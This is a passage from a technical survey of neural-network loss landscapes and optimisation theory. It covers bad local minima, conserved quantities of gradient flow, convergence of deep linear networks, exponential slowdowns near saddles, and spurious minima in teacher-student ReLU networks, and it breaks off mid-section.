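Sohl-Dickstein and Kawaguchi wrote their note to isolate the mechanism in two longer results. In the earlier one, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Adding One Neuron Can Eliminate All Bad Local Minima*, considered networks that sort inputs into two classes. They add one exponential neuron, which connects the input directly to the output,

$$\tilde f(x) = f(x;\theta) + a \exp(w \cdot x + b),$$

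and a penalty $\lambda a^2/2$ on its output weight. They assume a smooth loss of a suitable kind, such as a cubed hinge loss, and some setting of the original weights that classifies every training example correctly. Then every local minimum of the new loss is global, and $\theta$ there minimises both the original loss and the number of misclassified examples. The theorem makes no assumption about the original network's depth, width or activation function.

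The same combination of derivatives as above forces $a = 0$ at a local minimum, so the extra neuron is switched off there. Changing $w$ or $b$ then leaves the loss unchanged, so all nearby values of $w$ and $b$ also give local minima, and the derivative with respect to $a$ must vanish at each of them. That derivative is a weighted sum of the exponentials $e^{w \cdot x_i + b}$, where each weight is the slope of the loss on one example, up to sign. Exponentials with distinct $x_i$ are linearly independent, so the sum can vanish for all nearby $w$ only if every slope is zero, which means each example's loss is at its minimum.

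Kawaguchi and Kaelbling (2020, first circulated in 2019) extended this to regression and to more than two classes in *Elimination of All Bad Local Minima in Deep Learning*. Their method adds one exponential neuron per output and requires only that the loss be convex and differentiable in the network's output. They warn that the result does not guarantee efficient optimisation. If the modified loss has no local minima, the theorem is vacuously true, and they discuss cases in which the added parameter $b$ diverges.

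### Ruling out paths to infinity

Liang, Sun and Srikant, three of the four people who proved the 2018 theorem, changed the goal in *Revisiting Landscape Analysis in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) to a loss with no bad local minima and no path to infinity along which the loss keeps falling. They point out that even a linear network can violate the second condition. The loss $(xyz - 1)^2$ has no bad local minima, but along the points $(-1/k, \sqrt{k}, 1/k)$ it falls towards 1 as $k$ grows and $y$ goes to infinity.

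Their remedy is to penalise every weight, so that the loss goes to infinity in every direction. A penalty can create new bad minima, but they proved that a cubic one does not for two-class problems and networks with one hidden layer of squared ReLU units, provided the units outnumber the examples. Each unit has its own penalty strength, and almost every choice of small enough strengths works. A second theorem covers deep convolutional networks with many squared ReLU units in the last hidden layer.

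They prove that the network classifies every training example correctly at the remaining local minima, which is weaker than reaching the lowest loss. They also say that landscape analysis ignores how long an algorithm takes. With a small enough step, gradient descent now stays in a bounded region, but it may still spend a very long time near a saddle.

Paths to infinity also occur in unmodified networks. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) reports numerical solutions of gradient flow that start just beside a line of saddles. One trajectory enters a channel running in the direction of the line, then descends with an extremely small slope as the weights grow.

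### What gradient flow conserves

The path to infinity in $(xyz-1)^2$ is one that gradient flow never takes, for a reason already visible with two weights. Take the two-weight toy loss again, now written $\frac12(xy-1)^2$, with its strict saddle at the origin. Gradient flow obeys

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (1 - xy)\,y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = (1 - xy)\,x,$$

so that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(x^2 - y^2\right) = 2(1-xy)(xy - xy) = 0.$$

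Gradient flow keeps $x^2 - y^2$ constant, so the path stays on the hyperbola that contains its starting point. For a start at $(3, 0.1)$, the constant is 8.99, and the flow ends where this hyperbola meets the curve $xy = 1$, at about $(3.02, 0.33)$.

From $(1, -1)$ the conserved value is zero and the path stays on the line $y = -x$. There $dx/dt = -x(1+x^2)$, so the flow converges to the saddle at the origin and the loss never falls below $\frac12$. Changing the sign of $y$ and of the target turns this into a less contrived example, the start $(1,1)$ for the loss $\frac12(xy+1)^2$. Shamir (2018) gives essentially this version in a footnote to *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*. Starting every weight at 1 is the one-dimensional case of starting every layer at the identity matrix, which theorists have studied because it resembles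 residual networks.

A small disturbance prevents this failure. From $(1.001, -1)$, the flow passes the saddle and both weights reach about one half after roughly 7 units of time. Starting 1,000 times closer to the line adds only about 7 more units.

The conserved quantity also controls the tangent kernel $K = x^2 + y^2$. Since

$$K = \sqrt{(x^2 - y^2)^2 + 4x^2y^2},$$

$K$ can never fall below $|x^2 - y^2|$, which is the kind of lower bound along the whole path that Xie, Liang and Song lacked. Starting from $(3, 0.1)$, $K$ stays above 8.99 and the loss falls at least as fast as $e^{-17.98t}$. If the two weights have equal size, the bound is zero, so $K = 2|xy|$ can shrink to zero.

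For linear networks with one hidden layer, *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow* (2025) gives explicit convergence rates, which are slower when the layers differ less. Finite steps only approximately conserve this difference, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) shows that large steps can shrink it.

With three weights $x$, $y$ and $z$, gradient flow conserves $x^2 - y^2$ and $y^2 - z^2$. Along Liang, Sun and Srikant's path, $y^2 - x^2$ grows without limit, so gradient flow cannot follow it. They left open whether practical algorithms would diverge on such a landscape.

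### A convergence theorem for deep linear networks

For matrices in place of single weights, Arora, Golowich and colleagues (2018), in *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, turned the conserved quantity into a guarantee. They consider a linear network with $N$ layers and inputs rescaled to be uncorrelated and of equal size. Up to a constant, the squared loss is then

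$$\ell = \tfrac12 \|W_N \cdots W_1 - \Phi\|_F^2,$$

where $\Phi$ is a target matrix that depends on the data and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. No hidden layer may be narrower than both the input and the output.

The first condition on the initialization is that the layers are balanced. For each pair of neighbouring layers, let $B_j = W_j W_j^\top - W_{j+1}^\top W_{j+1}$. The network is $\delta$-balanced if none of the norms $\|B_j\|_F$ exceeds $\delta$. Gradient flow conserves every $B_j$, just as it conserves $x^2 - y^2$. When $\delta = 0$, all layers have the same non-zero singular values, and each is the $N$-th root of a singular value of the product $W = W_N \cdots W_1$, so no layer is nearly singular if the product is well-conditioned.

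The other condition is a deficiency margin $c > 0$, which means that

$$\|W - \Phi\|_F \le \sigma_{\min}(\Phi) - c,$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value. Every matrix at least as close to $\Phi$ as $W$ then has a smallest singular value of at least $c$. In other words, the start must already have a lower loss than any matrix without full rank.

For perfectly balanced layers, gradient flow satisfies

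$$\frac{d\ell}{dt} \le -2\,\sigma_{\min}(W)^{2(N-1)/N}\, \ell.$$

The loss never rises, so $W$ never gets further from $\Phi$. The margin then keeps $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ above $c$, and the loss falls at least as fast as $e^{-2c^{2(N-1)/N}t}$. This bound on the smallest singular value holds because the loss stays at or below its initial value, however far the individual weights move, so the proof avoids the circular argument that Zhao describes for wide networks.

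Arora and colleagues proved a version for finite steps and approximate balance. It requires

$$\delta \le \frac{c^2}{256 N^3 \|\Phi\|_F^{2(N-1)/N}}, \qquad \eta \le \frac{c^{(4N-2)/N}}{6144 N^3 \|\Phi\|_F^{(6N-4)/N}},$$

and the loss is then at most $\epsilon$ after $\frac{1}{\eta c^{2(N-1)/N}} \log\frac{\ell(0)}{\epsilon}$ iterations. In optimisation this is called linear convergence, since each further factor of ten in accuracy costs the same number of iterations.

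The theorem's constants are very conservative. For a network with three layers of one weight each, where the weights start equal with a product of 0.5 and the target is 1, the theorem allows a step size of about $6 \times 10^{-7}$ and guarantees that the loss falls by a factor of 1,000 within about 29 million iterations. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent achieves the same reduction in 14 iterations.

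### What fails when a condition is dropped

If either condition is dropped, training fails from some starts. The start $(1,-1)$ is perfectly balanced but has no deficiency margin, since its product, $-1$, is further from the target than zero is. Training from there fails for any step size, because each update keeps $y = -x$. Arora and colleagues proved that such failures exist for every even depth and any width shared by all layers.

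If we keep the margin condition but drop the balance condition, then for any step size $\eta$ there are starts from which the loss never falls below some positive constant. When the layers are very unequal, the surface can be steep enough to make gradient descent overshoot. Neither condition is necessary for every start. For example, gradient flow converges quickly from $(3, 0.1)$, which is far from balanced.

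With a single output and small random weights, the margin condition holds with probability close to one half, because the start must be closer to the target than zero is. Small weights also make the layers nearly balanced in absolute terms, but they make the margin tiny and the guaranteed convergence rate slow. Arora and colleagues therefore proposed drawing the product $W$ at random and splitting it into perfectly balanced layers. They proved that, for networks with one output, this leads to convergence with constant probability.

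They tested the scheme on the gas-sensor data that Arora, Cohen and Hazan had used, and tuned the step size separately for each scale of the initial weights. When the weights were drawn independently, as is usual, a three-layer network converged within a few hundred iterations for a range of scales, but took orders of magnitude longer outside that range. For an eight-layer network the range was narrow, and at some scales the network had not converged after a million iterations. With balanced initial weights, both networks converged quickly at almost every scale tried. Balanced initial weights also improved the training of a ReLU network on MNIST, although the theorem covers neither ReLU networks nor SGD.

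Training alone does not balance layers that start out unbalanced. In experiments with two- and four-layer linear networks, *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) found that SGD reduced the imbalance relative to the size of the weights, but mostly because the weights grew. The layers never became as balanced as those that started out balanced.

Later work has relaxed the conditions in particular cases. *Global Convergence of Four-Layer Matrix Factorization under Random Initialization* (2025) covers random starts with four layers, and notes that earlier results did not guarantee global convergence from such starts for general linear networks with more than two layers. For two layers, *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (2026) proves linear convergence for small enough steps if a certain gap, which depends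 on the covariance of the initial weights, is positive. The initial loss does not have to be low.

### Time that grows exponentially with depth

Shamir studied losses of the form $f(w_1 w_2 \cdots w_k)$, where each of the $k$ layers is a single weight. A typical case is $f(p) = (p+1)^2$, for which the product must reach $-1$. These losses have no bad local minima. His main theorem covers starts from which gradient descent eventually succeeds, and shows that for standard random starts the number of iterations grows exponentially with $k$.

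The standard Xavier initialisation here draws each weight with mean zero and variance one. The derivative with respect to one weight contains the product of all the others, and for Gaussian weights each factor has an average size of about 0.8. With 50 layers, the product of 49 such weights has an average size of about $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$, and typical products are much smaller. Shamir proved that the gradient is also exponentially small throughout a neighbourhood of the starting point. With probability $1 - e^{-\Omega(k)}$, gradient descent therefore needs at least $e^{\Omega(k)}$ iterations to get within a fixed distance of the lowest loss, even if the step size grows exponentially with $k$ at a small enough rate. Here $\Omega(k)$ means at least some constant times $k$.

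Training is still slow when all the weights start close to 1 and the target is negative. At first the weights shrink together. Once they are around three quarters, their product is about $(3/4)^k$, and progress nearly stops. After a long time one weight crosses zero, the others start growing again, and training finishes. Shamir also proved a nearly matching upper bound for the squared loss, of the form $e^{ck}$ up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The bound holds under mild conditions, which include some difference in size between the weights.

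Real layers are wider than one unit, so he ran gradient descent on products of 25-by-25 matrices, with the negative identity matrix $-I$ as the target. He used depths from two to eight, with 50 runs per setting and a limit of a billion iterations. The time to bring the loss below 0.1 appeared to grow exponentially with depth under Xavier initialisation and when the matrices started very close to the identity. It did not grow exponentially when they started with larger random deviations from the identity.

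Shamir's explanation is that a single number must pass through zero to change sign, while a matrix can go around the zero matrix. In this experiment, the product of the matrices still had to become singular on the way to the target $-I$ if its determinant was initially positive, because $-I$ has a negative determinant in 25 dimensions. But a singular matrix can be far from zero, and the gradient there need not be small. From experiments with other targets, he concluded that exponential slowdown is possible in wider networks but not particularly common. He also noted that added noise, adaptive step sizes or a different initialisation might avoid it.

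### Strict saddles one after another

Gradient descent takes a long time in Shamir's example because of a nearly flat region around a non-strict saddle. Strict saddles, which the theorem of Lee and colleagues covers, can also cause exponential delays if there are many of them. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) constructs a smooth function of $d$ variables on which gradient descent must pass $d$ strict saddles one after another.

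Two variables are enough to show the mechanism. Near the first saddle, let the function be $-\gamma x_1^2 + \beta x_2^2$, with $\beta > \gamma > 0$. Each step multiplies $x_1$ by $1 + 2\eta\gamma$, which carries the path away from the saddle, and multiplies $x_2$ by $1 - 2\eta\beta$. Near the second saddle the function curves down along $x_2$, so $x_2$ must now grow. But the first saddle has shrunk it exponentially, and the longer gradient descent spent there, the smaller $x_2$ has become. If leaving the first saddle took $t_1$ steps, then leaving the second happens no earlier than step

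$$t_2 \ge \frac{\beta + \gamma}{\gamma}\, t_1.$$

Each further saddle multiplies the total number of steps again, by a factor of about 3.7 for the values Du and colleagues chose, $\beta = e$ and $\gamma = 1$. Passing ten saddles takes more than 100,000 times as many steps as passing the first. Gradient descent started uniformly at random in the cube $[-1,1]^d$ stays a fixed distance away from every local minimum for $e^{\Omega(d)}$ steps, with probability one.

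Perturbed gradient descent removes this delay by adding a small random displacement whenever the gradient is small and none has been added recently. This restores $x_2$ to a moderate size at each saddle, so each takes about the same time to escape, and the total time is polynomial in $d$. In simulations with five and ten dimensions, the plateaus of plain gradient descent lengthened by a steady factor from one saddle to the next, while those of the perturbed version stayed about equal. Du and colleagues expect ordinary SGD to remain slow in the worst case, unless its noise acts in every direction.

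Du and colleagues built the function for this purpose from quadratics and polynomial splines, with its minima outside the region where training starts. It is evidence against a general theorem about strict saddles, but we can infer little from it about how often network training encounters such a sequence of saddles. Du and colleagues also cite a matrix problem where gradient descent stays away from all saddles. Zuo (2020), in *Notes on Worst-case Inefficiency of Gradient Descent Even in R^2*, found an example of the slowdown with only two variables, so it does not require high dimension.

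### When an extra unit slows learning

In ReLU networks, convergence can be slow even after training has passed every saddle. Xu and Du (2023), in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, studied a student network trained to match a teacher that is a single ReLU unit. The student is a sum of $n$ ReLU units, with all output weights fixed at 1. The inputs are Gaussian, and the loss is the expected squared error over the input distribution. Earlier work had shown that the loss falls exponentially with time when $n = 1$. Xu and Du proved that it falls only like $t^{-3}$ when $n \geq 2$, so reducing the loss by another factor of 1,000 requires training for ten times as long.

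Their proof divides training into three phases. The units start very small, and in the first phase they turn towards $v$ while still short. In the second, they lengthen together until their sum nearly matches $v$, and the error falls exponentially. In the last phase, only small differences in direction remain, and these disappear slowly.

The simplest case has two units that mirror each other on either side of $v$, each at an angle $\theta$ to it. Once their sum equals $v$, the student errs only on inputs that activate exactly one unit, which are nearly perpendicular to $v$. These make up a fraction of inputs proportional to $\theta$, and the squared error on them is proportional to $\theta^2$, so the loss is proportional to $\theta^3$. The angle obeys $d\theta/dt \approx -\theta^2/\pi$, so it shrinks like $\pi/t$, which gives the $t^{-3}$ rate for the loss.

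The slowdown is connected to unit diversity. Under gradient flow the loss falls at the relative rate $\|\nabla L\|^2/L$, which is about $3\theta/\pi$, or $3/t$, in the mirrored case. Xie, Liang and Song's inequality would keep this rate above a fixed positive constant. In the mirrored case the rate goes to zero as the units align, but its integral over time still grows without limit, like a logarithm, so training succeeds slowly.

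The loss avoids the slow phase and falls exponentially if the units start out all identical or all pointing along $v$. A random start has probability zero of meeting either condition. To show that convergence is slow from typical starts, Xu and Du tracked the distances between the units' components perpendicular to $v$ and proved that the sum of these distances shrinks no faster than $1/t$.

The upper bound holds for gradient descent and the lower bound for gradient flow, and both assume extremely small initial weights. The formal theorem requires an initial scale below a multiple of $n^{-4226}$, which is about $10^{-1272}$ for two units. This requirement seems to be a by-product of the proof, since the paper's simulations showed the same slow decay from an initial scale of 0.1.

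Wider networks can still train faster in practice. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) reports experiments with students of increasing width, including convolutional networks and transformers. As width grew, the Hessian became better conditioned and convergence improved. In one small example, two student units converged to nearly the same input weight and together fit a single teacher unit, with output weights of 6.62 and 3.38 in place of 10. These results are consistent with Xu and Du's theorem, which compares one unit with several in the long run. Its $t^{-3}$ rate is the same for every $n \ge 2$, but it does not rule out a wider student reaching a given error sooner than a narrower one.

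## A small ReLU network whose bad minima are reached or avoided

In Xu and Du's problem, the teacher was a single ReLU unit, and extra student units at worst slowed training. If the teacher has six or more units, gradient descent can converge to a loss above zero.

Let the teacher have $M$ units with vectors $v_1, \dots, v_M$ of length 1, all perpendicular to one another. The student has $n$ units $w_1, \dots, w_n$. All output weights are 1, the inputs are Gaussian, and the loss is an average over every possible input:

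$$L = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0, w_i\cdot x) - \sum_{j=1}^{M} \max(0, v_j \cdot x)\Big)^2\Big].$$

The lowest loss is zero whenever $n \ge M$, since the student can copy the teacher. The number of examples is effectively infinite, so the tangent kernel always has zero eigenvalues, however diverse the units are. Xie, Liang and Song's bound therefore can't rule out bad minima. At a bad minimum, the whole residual lies along eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero.

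### A proof by computer

Nobody has a formula for all the critical points of this loss. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, got around this by letting gradient descent find a candidate and then proving that a true minimum lies next to it. Suppose that at the candidate the gradient has norm at most $\epsilon$, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue is $\lambda > 0$, and the third derivative in any direction is at most $B$ nearby. By Taylor's theorem, a step of length $t$ in any direction changes the loss by at least

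$$t\left(\frac{\lambda}{2}t - \frac{B}{6}t^2 - \epsilon\right).$$

If $\epsilon$ is small enough, this is positive at some small radius, roughly $2\epsilon/\lambda$. The loss is then higher everywhere on the sphere of that radius than at its centre, so the point in the ball with the lowest loss lies strictly inside it and is a local minimum. A bound on how fast the loss can change shows that the loss at this minimum is not zero. Safran and Shamir checked the conditions with symbolic arithmetic of guaranteed precision to rule out rounding errors.

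They proved in this way that bad minima exist for $n = M$ from 6 to 20, and for several cases with $n = M+1$. The result also holds for any higher input dimension and, when that dimension is high, for nearly all randomly drawn teachers.

They also trained networks of each size from 1,000 random starts and counted how often training ended in such a minimum. For $n = M$, the share was 0.3% at six units, 34.6% at ten, 89.7% at 17 and 94% at 20. Adding one extra unit at $M = 17$ reduced the share to 20.9%. With two or more extra units, and at most 20 in total, they found none.

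With fewer than six units, their runs always seemed to reach a global minimum. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) reports that with two student and two teacher units, no bad minima exist as long as both student weights are nonzero. A saddle affects training in this case. When the initial weights are small, gradient flow first learns the direction midway between the two teacher units, and the student units separate only afterwards.

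### Units that point the wrong way

At the six-unit minimum, five student units lie close to their teachers $v_2, \dots, v_6$. The sixth should match $v_1$, but its component along $v_1$ is $-0.60$. The other five lean slightly towards $v_1$, each with a component of $0.31$.

To see why this arrangement is stable, write $\max(0,z)$ as $\frac12 z + \frac12|z|$. Since $x$ and $-x$ are equally likely, the two halves contribute separately to the loss:

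$$L = \frac18\Big\|\sum_i w_i - \sum_j v_j\Big\|^2 + \frac18\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_i |w_i\cdot x| - \sum_j |v_j\cdot x|\Big)^2\Big].$$

Flipping the sign of a unit doesn't change the second term, so a unit at $-v_1$ fits that term as well as one at $v_1$. The error affects only the first term, which depends only on the sum of the units, so the other units can compensate by tilting toward $v_1$. In the six-unit example, the components along $v_1$ add up to $5 \times 0.308 - 0.6015 = 0.94$, close to the teacher's 1, and the first term contributes only about 0.0005 to the total loss of 0.025. To point the right way, the sixth unit would have to rotate through directions perpendicular to $v_1$ or shrink to zero, and either path increases the second term if the other units stay in place.

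Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli identified this compensation as the general mechanism in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026). Their experiments with other activation functions fit the decomposition. Leaky ReLU networks also ended up with opposed units, but networks with the error function, a smooth S-shaped curve, did not. The error function is odd, so it has no part that ignores the sign of its input.

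### The overlap variables

Because the inputs are Gaussian, the loss depends on the weights only through inner products. Huang and colleagues collect these in two matrices of overlaps,

$$Q_{ij} = w_i \cdot w_j, \qquad R_{im} = w_i \cdot v_m,$$

and gradient flow on the weights becomes a closed set of equations for $Q$ and $R$. For example, with time scaled to absorb the step size,

$$\frac{dR_{im}}{dt} = \sum_{l=1}^{M} I(w_i, v_m, v_l) - \sum_{j=1}^{n} I(w_i, v_m, w_j),$$

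where $I(a,b,c)$ is the average of $(b \cdot x)\max(0, c\cdot x)$ over all inputs, counting only those with $a \cdot x > 0$. It has an explicit formula in the overlaps. With 17 units on each side there are 442 distinct variables, whatever the input dimension.

Setting the time derivatives to zero gives equations for the fixed points, but these have too many unknowns to solve without further assumptions. In trained networks, the units fell into two groups, with $k_1$ units opposed to their teachers and the rest aligned, and the overlaps within each group were nearly uniform. Assuming exact uniformity reduces the case $n = M$ to 11 equations, which Newton's method can solve for each $k_1$. Each solution has its own loss; $k_1 = 0$ is the global minimum, and the six-unit minimum belongs to the family $k_1 = 1$.

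Huang and colleagues then integrated the flow from 10,000 random starts for a teacher with 17 units. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in each family. The columns do not add up to 100 because some runs ended elsewhere, including in families with more opposed units.

| Opposed units $k_1$ | $n = 17$ | $n = 18$ | $n = 19$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09 | 59.29 | 99.63 |
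| 1 | 27.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 29.05 | 2.10 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 18.94 | 10.83 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 7.55 | 8.99 | 0 |

The same paper reports other results for what should be the same experiment. The next table gives the percentage of runs that reached the global minimum, again from 10,000 starts.

| Training rule | $n = 17$ | $n = 18$ | $n = 19$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow, from the table of families | 13.09 | 59.29 | 99.63 |
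| Gradient descent, from the comparison of rules | 13.25 | 64.18 | 77.50 |
| Gradient descent, from the appendix | 13.18 | 57.50 | not given |
| Gradient descent, output weights trained too | 13.24 | 67.91 | 99.48 |

With 10,000 runs, the standard error is at most half a percentage point, so chance could explain the differences at $n = 17$ but not the gap between 99.63% and 77.50% at $n = 19$. One possible cause is a difference in when the runs stop and what counts as zero loss. The appendix classes 5.62% of the 18-unit runs as neither local nor global minima. If the loss falls only as a power of time near the global minimum, as Xu and Du proved for a one-unit teacher, a run converging to zero loss could stop before it reaches the threshold. In both sets of figures, the success rate rises with extra units, from about 13% to at least 57% with one and at least 77% with two.

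### What an extra unit does to a bad minimum

Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, looked for the geometric reason. Splitting one unit $w_i$ at a bad minimum into two units, $\alpha w_i$ and $(1-\alpha) w_i$, leaves the network's function unchanged, and the new point is still critical. If the two copies then move by small amounts in opposite directions, their effects cancel to first order because they are active on the same inputs. The part of the Hessian built from the output gradients, in Petersen and Zech's decomposition, therefore contributes nothing along this direction. Only the part that depends on the residual remains, and it can have negative curvature.

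They proved that it does so for at least one unit if $n \le M$ and the lengths of the student's units add up to at most $M$. Splitting that unit turns the minimum into a saddle. In the six-unit example, the lengths add up to 5.98, just under the limit. They then ran gradient descent 500 times for each size from 6 to 100 units. Every minimum they found met the condition, and splitting any of its units would have turned it into a saddle.

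The theorem covers only old minima carried over into a wider network. The wider network can also have new minima, and the rows for $k_1 \ge 2$ in the first table show that training reaches some of them. Huang and colleagues describe these as coupled structures that can't arise from adding an inactive unit to a smaller solution.

How many extra units it takes to remove a family of minima depends on its symmetry. Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, proved that minima at which every unit opposes its teacher become saddles after one extra unit. Minima that single out one teacher unit, like the six-unit example, become saddles only after two. The zero in the first table for $k_1 = 1$ and $n = 18$ is therefore better read as a sign that runs almost never end at such minima than as the disappearance of the family, which is how Huang and colleagues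 read it. Safran and Shamir had verified a minimum with eight teacher units and nine student units in which two student units together oppose a single teacher unit, and gradient descent found it once in 1,000 runs. Arjevani and Field explain that these minima are rarely reached because, with one extra unit, they are close to becoming unstable and nearby saddles shrink the region from which training reaches them.

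Safran and Shamir's conjecture that enough extra units might remove every bad minimum is false for teachers whose units are not perpendicular. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) proves that, for three teacher units in the plane at angles of 0, 150 and 240 degrees, a bad minimum with positive student weights exists for every $n \ge 3$. This minimum is strict at $n = 3$ and flat in wider networks.

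Extra units also change the loss around the global minima. With $n = M$, the global minima are isolated points, one for each way of pairing student units with teachers, and the loss is strongly convex around each. With $n > M$, they form continuous sets, because several student units can share one teacher. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* derives a lower bound on how much an extra unit raises the chance of starting near a global minimum, for one-dimensional inputs and outputs. But Safran and colleagues proved that with $n > M$ the loss is no longer convex even locally, and that no inequality of the form $\|\nabla L\|^2 \ge cL$ with $c > 0$ holds near a differentiable global minimum. Xie, Liang and Song wanted an inequality of this type, which is the usual way to guarantee fast convergence near a minimum.

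### Forcing the units to stay diverse

The penalty on overlap that Xie, Liang and Song proposed only discourages units from aligning. Huang and colleagues tested two harder constraints.

The milder constraint fixes the length of every unit at 1 and leaves the directions free. The families of minima remain, and at $n = 17$ the success rate was 14.12%, about the same as without the constraint. If the network has more units than the teacher, it cannot reach zero loss. A ReLU unit of length 1 has an average output of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so the average summed output of $n$ units exceeds the teacher's by $(n-M)/\sqrt{2\pi}$, and the loss is at least $(n-M)^2/(4\pi)$. This lower bound is 0.08 for one extra unit and 0.32 for two. The 58.35% success rate reported at $n = 18$ therefore counts runs with a loss below 0.1, and at $n = 19$ the best loss found was about 0.355.

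The stricter constraint keeps the units orthonormal, so $Q$ is always the identity matrix. Huang and colleagues argue that this rules out the families above, since compensation requires units to change their lengths and overlaps. But at $n = M = 17$, no run reached the global minimum within 12 million steps. After 20 million, the final losses were spread in one broad peak between 0.18 and 0.30 instead of clustering at the usual discrete levels. The method did work with two student units and two teacher units. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that student units normally become correlated for a while before each aligns with a teacher unit, and the constraint prevents this.

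The update rule may be just as much to blame. Let $Z$ be the gradient as a matrix with one row per unit, and let $W$ hold the units as orthonormal rows. The rule replaces $Z$ with

$$Z - Z W^\top W,$$

which removes every component of the update that lies in the space the units already span. Orthonormality requires less than this, because the units could still rotate together within that space. Here the gradient is always a combination of student and teacher vectors. Once the student's units span the same space as the teacher's, the rule deletes the entire update and training stops, whether or not any unit matches a teacher.

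So every orthonormal set in the teacher's space is a resting point, which would explain the missing levels. The size of the losses also fits this explanation. If 17 orthonormal units span the teacher's space and have the right sum but are otherwise rotated at random, the loss is about 0.17, just below the observed range. A rule that permits rotation would test the constraint more fairly.

Even such a rule might not avoid bad critical points, because lack of diversity isn't what is wrong with these minima. At the six-unit minimum, all the angles between units are within one degree of 90. The lengths are what break orthonormality: 0.78 for the opposed unit and 1.04 for the others. A fully opposed arrangement satisfies the constraint exactly. If

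$$w_i = -v_i + \frac{2}{M}\sum_j v_j,$$

the units are orthonormal and have the same sum as the teacher's, and by symmetry this is a critical point of the constrained problem, with a loss of about 0.1 at $M = 17$. Diverse units can therefore still be matched to the wrong signs. Methods that orthogonalise each update and leave the weights free are a different matter, and these runs say nothing about them.

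### The case for studying the landscape

This problem is also the best evidence so far that critical points are informative about training. Final losses in the unconstrained runs cluster at a few levels, and for $n = 17$ and $n = 18$ these are the levels that Huang and colleagues computed from the fixed-point equations. They took the block pattern from trained networks, but given that pattern, the loss values follow from the equations without any simulation of training. As the input dimension fell from 784 to 392 to 196, the clusters became broader but stayed centred on the predicted values. SGD on fresh examples follows the same equations if its step size shrinks to zero as the dimension grows, so the predictions also apply to it in that limit.

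The percentages came from running the flow, not from the fixed points, and training need not stop at every minimum that exists. *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima* (Christof and Kowalczyk, 2022) proves that bad minima exist for practically any target when inputs are bounded, units have an adjustable offset, and the activation function has a straight segment, as the ReLU does. If every unit operates on its straight segment, the network computes a linear function plus a constant. The best such fit is a local minimum, and it is a bad one unless the target itself has that form. Because nearly all training problems have bad minima, their existence can't explain why some succeed and others fail.

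The teacher-student problem also has unreachable minima. For $n = M$, the fully opposed arrangement lies close to a true local minimum, whose loss tends to $\frac12 - \frac1\pi \approx 0.18$ as $M$ grows. Arjevani and Field report that SGD from standard random starts does not find it. The average loss at a random start grows in proportion to $M$ and is far higher than the loss at this minimum, so SGD does not avoid it by starting below it. All units need compensation at this minimum, which weakens the suggestion by Huang and colleagues that families become unstable once too many units need it.

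Curvature does little to distinguish the minima that training finds from those it misses. In *Hidden Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Arjevani (2023) found that the Hessian eigenvalues of the two kinds agree up to terms of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d = M$. He also found that differences in those small terms change the symmetry of the paths along which the loss rises most slowly from the minimum. This distinguishes the minima locally, but it does not yet explain why gradient descent from a random start ends at one kind and never at the other.

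## Very wide networks, whose units barely move

In the teacher-student problem the number of inputs was effectively infinite, so the tangent kernel always had zero eigenvalues. With a finite training set and enough units, the smallest eigenvalue can stay above a fixed positive number throughout training. Du and colleagues proved this for two-layer ReLU networks in 2018, which gave a first answer to the question Xie, Liang and Song had left open. The proof works because the networks are so wide that each unit hardly moves, but this also limits what the proof can explain.

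### How the kernel controls the loss

The residual equation follows from the chain rule. Gradient flow moves the weights according to $d\theta/dt = -\frac1m \sum_j r_j g_j$, where $g_j$ is the output gradient on example $j$, so

$$\frac{dr_i}{dt} = g_i \cdot \frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac1m \sum_j (g_i \cdot g_j)\, r_j, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = -\frac1m K r.$$

This is exact at any width, even though $K$ changes along the path.

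The exponential bound on the loss takes one more line. If the smallest eigenvalue of $K$ never falls below $\lambda_0 > 0$, then

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \frac1m\, r \cdot \frac{dr}{dt} = -\frac{1}{m^2}\, r^\top K r \le -\frac{2\lambda_0}{m} L,$$

and integrating gives $L(t) \le L(0)\, e^{-2\lambda_0 t/m}$.

For example, suppose $K$ is constant and $K/m$ has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01. The two components of the error shrink like $e^{-t}$ and $e^{-0.01t}$, so they take about 4.6 and 460 units of time to fall to 1% of their initial size. If they start out equal, the loss falls to 46% of its initial value by time 4.6 and then declines very slowly. If the slow component holds only 1% of the squared error at the start, the loss is already below 1% of its initial value by time 4.6. The bound from the smallest eigenvalue is the same in both cases, because it covers the worst case, in which all the error is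 in the slow component.

Slow learning along directions with small eigenvalues can even be useful. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, studied diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. During training, each image appears many times with different noise, which splits the kernel's spectrum in two. The large eigenvalues correspond to general features of the data, and the smallest to the noise added to particular images. A model therefore learns to generate new images long before it memorises its training set.

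### The argument for wide networks

Du and colleagues consider the network

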